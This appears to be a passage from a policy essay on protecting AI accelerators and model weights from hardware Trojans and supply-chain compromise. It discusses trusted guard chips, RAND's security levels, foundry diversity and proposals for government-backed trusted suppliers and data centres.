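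*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting the guard much closer to the accelerator. An AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor", which would monitor all data entering or leaving the chip and could encrypt it. If someone opened the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys. The proposal is mainly for verifying and enforcing rules on how people use AI chips, but a guard against Trojans would need the same position. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider placing similar functions in network cards and switches. They regard protection against physical attacks by states as an unsolved problem.

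Unlike accelerators, guard chips would fit easily into the capacity of trusted plants. If each guard is 50 square millimetres and is made at 12 nm with 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a wafer gives about 1,250 good dies. One guard for each of the 440,000 GPUs in Colossus 2 would take about 350 wafers, less than 0.1 percent of what GlobalFoundries' Malta site can process in a year. Even a development cost of $50 million would add only about $114 per accelerator.

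Small chips are also much easier to check. At the pace of the 2023 inspection experiment on a 65 nm chip, where the blue team missed nothing, one microscope could photograph the bottom layer of a 10-square-millimetre guard in about five days. RAND also wants formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design does what its specification requires, for the most important hardware. Nobody could do that for a whole accelerator, but it is realistic for a simple guard, and it addresses design flaws that a trusted factory would faithfully reproduce. There is some precedent for open designs that anyone can examine, such as OpenTitan. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that open-source processors are far slower than leading AI hardware, but speed matters much less in a guard.

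A guard at the edge of an enclave could stop an altered accelerator from sending out the weights in bulk, connecting to an unapproved address, or transmitting unencrypted data. If the guard generated the keys for outgoing traffic, a Trojan in the accelerator couldn't weaken them. RAND also proposes that the boundary hardware add noise and random delays, which make it harder to send hidden signals through timing. Some of the experts RAND interviewed called output limits incredibly useful, while others argued that they don't work and would seriously disrupt legitimate use.

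Guards protect much less against sabotage, because a guard outside the accelerator can't distinguish a wrong number caused by a Trojan from one caused by a poorly trained model. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that trusted hardware could recheck a random fraction of the calculations, but a single well-timed error would probably go undetected, as it would with spot checks by a trusted die inside the package.

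The best place for a guard is on the accelerator's own die, where it can monitor the chip's activity and is difficult to tamper with, but the untrusted foundry would then make the guard too. A separate trusted chip avoids this problem but can monitor less. It would also struggle to keep up with traffic between accelerators. If each accelerator exchanged 10 terabits per second with its neighbours and one encryption circuit could handle 100 gigabits per second, the guard would need 100 of those circuits. Separate guards therefore make more sense on the slow links out of an enclave than on the fast ones inside it.

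Relying so heavily on one small device makes its supplier an obvious target. RAND cites Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines that the CIA and German intelligence secretly bought, which gave them access to secrets from dozens of countries over several decades. The draft requires two encryptors from different companies, which protects against a single bad supplier, but it doesn't require different foundries. If both companies had their chips made at the same foundry, one dishonest engineer there might be able to compromise both. A developer should therefore use two foundries as well, which is possible because the chips are simple enough for several accredited plants to make on older nodes.

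### What RAND and Nevo propose for the supply chain

RAND's 2024 report covers the theft of model weights but not sabotage. For SL5, it recommends that an AI company either develop its own hardware or buy only from providers vetted and recommended by a highly reliable source, such as the US national security community, which could supply a short list. At SL4, one level lower, RAND calls for auditors to examine the source code of all hardware in use, and it identifies GPUs and network cards as a particularly large gap. RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require government help.

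RAND doesn't expect any one of these measures to hold by itself. It recommends eight security layers, each of which should protect the weights even if all the others have failed. If the layers were independent and an attacker had an even chance of defeating each one, the chance of defeating all eight would be 1 in 256. A Trojan in an accelerator breaks that independence. If three of the layers were memory isolation, attestation and link encryption, and the same altered chip defeated all three, they would count as one layer and the attacker's chance would rise to 1 in 64.

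*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is somewhat more hopeful. It suggests that several layers of standard security might be enough, even with insecure AI chips, for a data centre that rival states would both have to trust and where hidden hardware flaws are a serious worry. This is plausible for theft, because a thief would still have to get the weights past the guards and the output limit, but less convincing for sabotage, which can happen entirely inside the accelerator.

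Nevo, who also led RAND's report, proposed in 2025 that the government take on much of the work. The Commerce Department would trace AI components from manufacture to installation, including shipping routes where someone could tamper with them, and look for parts with only one source. The government could then draw up lists of trusted suppliers with strict security standards, pay for domestic production of the most critical components, and keep a strategic reserve. It would also share some of the anti-tamper technology it has so far kept to itself and set up laboratories to test attacks on AI hardware.

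Nevo argues for public funding because companies bear only part of the harm from a compromised system. If a foreign state plants a backdoor to use in a future war, the company's profits don't suffer in peacetime. If only one company pays for better security, it may also fall behind its competitors. These incentives help explain why developers haven't demanded trusted chips, even though the extra cost per accelerator could be small.

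By contrast, Thiergart argued in a 2025 talk that, with perhaps one or two years to prepare, there is no time to bring the supply chain to the United States, so AI labs need other controls to compensate for foreign hardware. The two positions are compatible if the government concentrates on guard chips. Domestic plants could make those within a few years, while most accelerators and their memory would still come from abroad.

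A reserve is harder to justify for accelerators because fifty thousand B200s would cost about $1.9 billion at 2025 prices, and newer models would soon outperform them. Still, a reserve would give inspectors time to examine a sample before anyone used the chips, and protect against a sudden loss of supply.

Nevo's most useful proposal for access is for the Department of Defense or the Department of Energy to start with small pilot sites that run models but don't train them from scratch, then move to full-scale SL5 data centres costing tens of billions of dollars. The government would own the data centres and run them in partnership with companies, much as it does with the national laboratories. Each data centre would have a government sponsor from the start, so it could probably order guard chips through TAPO, which a private developer can't do on its own. But the developer would have to run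 its most valuable models on the government's premises, and it could lose access to the whole data centre in a dispute like Anthropic's.
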